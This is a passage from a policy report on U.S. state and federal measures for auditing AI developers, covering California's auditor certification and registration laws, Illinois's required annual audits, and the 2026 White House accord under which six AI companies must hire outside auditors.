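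| Virginia HB 797 | Tells a state commission to recommend a licensing system for AI auditors | A licensing bill could follow in early 2027 | No |

Illinois is the only one of the three states that creates demand for audits, because its law requires frontier developers to have an outside audit every year. Like California's SB 53, the law also makes them publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and update it every year. Auditors can check developers against the specific promises in that plan.

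California's two new laws focus on the quality of auditors. According to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency will require "independent verification organizations" to have suitable expertise, use credible methods and remain independent of the companies they assess. Working groups will help identify safety standards. But the whole framework is voluntary, and the developers with the most to hide are the most likely to opt out.

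The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes an early version of the bill that would have protected companies from civil lawsuits over harm caused by AI that an approved private body had certified. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to prefer the most lenient certifier. Injured people would have had no claim if the certifier was wrong. McNerney's office lists no such protection among the features of the law that passed.

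A later draft, which the California State Assembly analysed, would have created a new commission to write minimum and advanced standards, with a procedure for suspending auditors' registration. The final version instead relies on an existing agency, which is cheaper, but the agency has many other duties.

AB 1405 is stricter, because unregistered auditors can't lawfully do the work. It became law on the same day as SB 813 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A register makes it easier for customers to find auditors and for the state to remove bad ones, but it doesn't stop a company from choosing the most lenient auditor on the list. If a state defines auditing too broadly, registration could also discourage academics and journalists from testing systems uninvited. That would be a serious loss, since outsiders exposed the faults in face-analysis software and the Dutch student grants.

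In September 2026, California passed another law, known as Adam's Law, on children's safety with companion chatbots, a product that the EU's risk tiers treat lightly. Goyal and colleagues cite it among recent laws that require audits or related assessments. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, would require audits of frontier developers nationwide.

### The White House accord

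Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised the federal government that they will hire auditors without waiting for such a law. They signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). By 31 December, each company must form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. Further deadlines in January cover standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

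These promises are more specific than most that companies made to the White House in 2023, because outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor by a certain date. But *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that companies face no penalty for missing the deadline. The administration is considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

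Hiring an auditor is also the easiest part to verify. A company could meet the deadline with anything from a three-week test to an ongoing inspection of its whole business. Because the companies choose their own auditors, they could pick lenient ones, as Gujarat's factories could. Several of the six companies are based in California, where the state's register could screen out some unqualified auditors, but the companies would still choose which registered auditor to hire.

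The accord would be much stronger if an outside body assigned the auditors, or at least approved them, and if a federal agency received their full reports. The companies could reasonably ask the agency to keep security details and trade secrets confidential. But if only a company's managers see a bad report, they can release the model anyway, and neither the government nor the public will know that the auditor objected.
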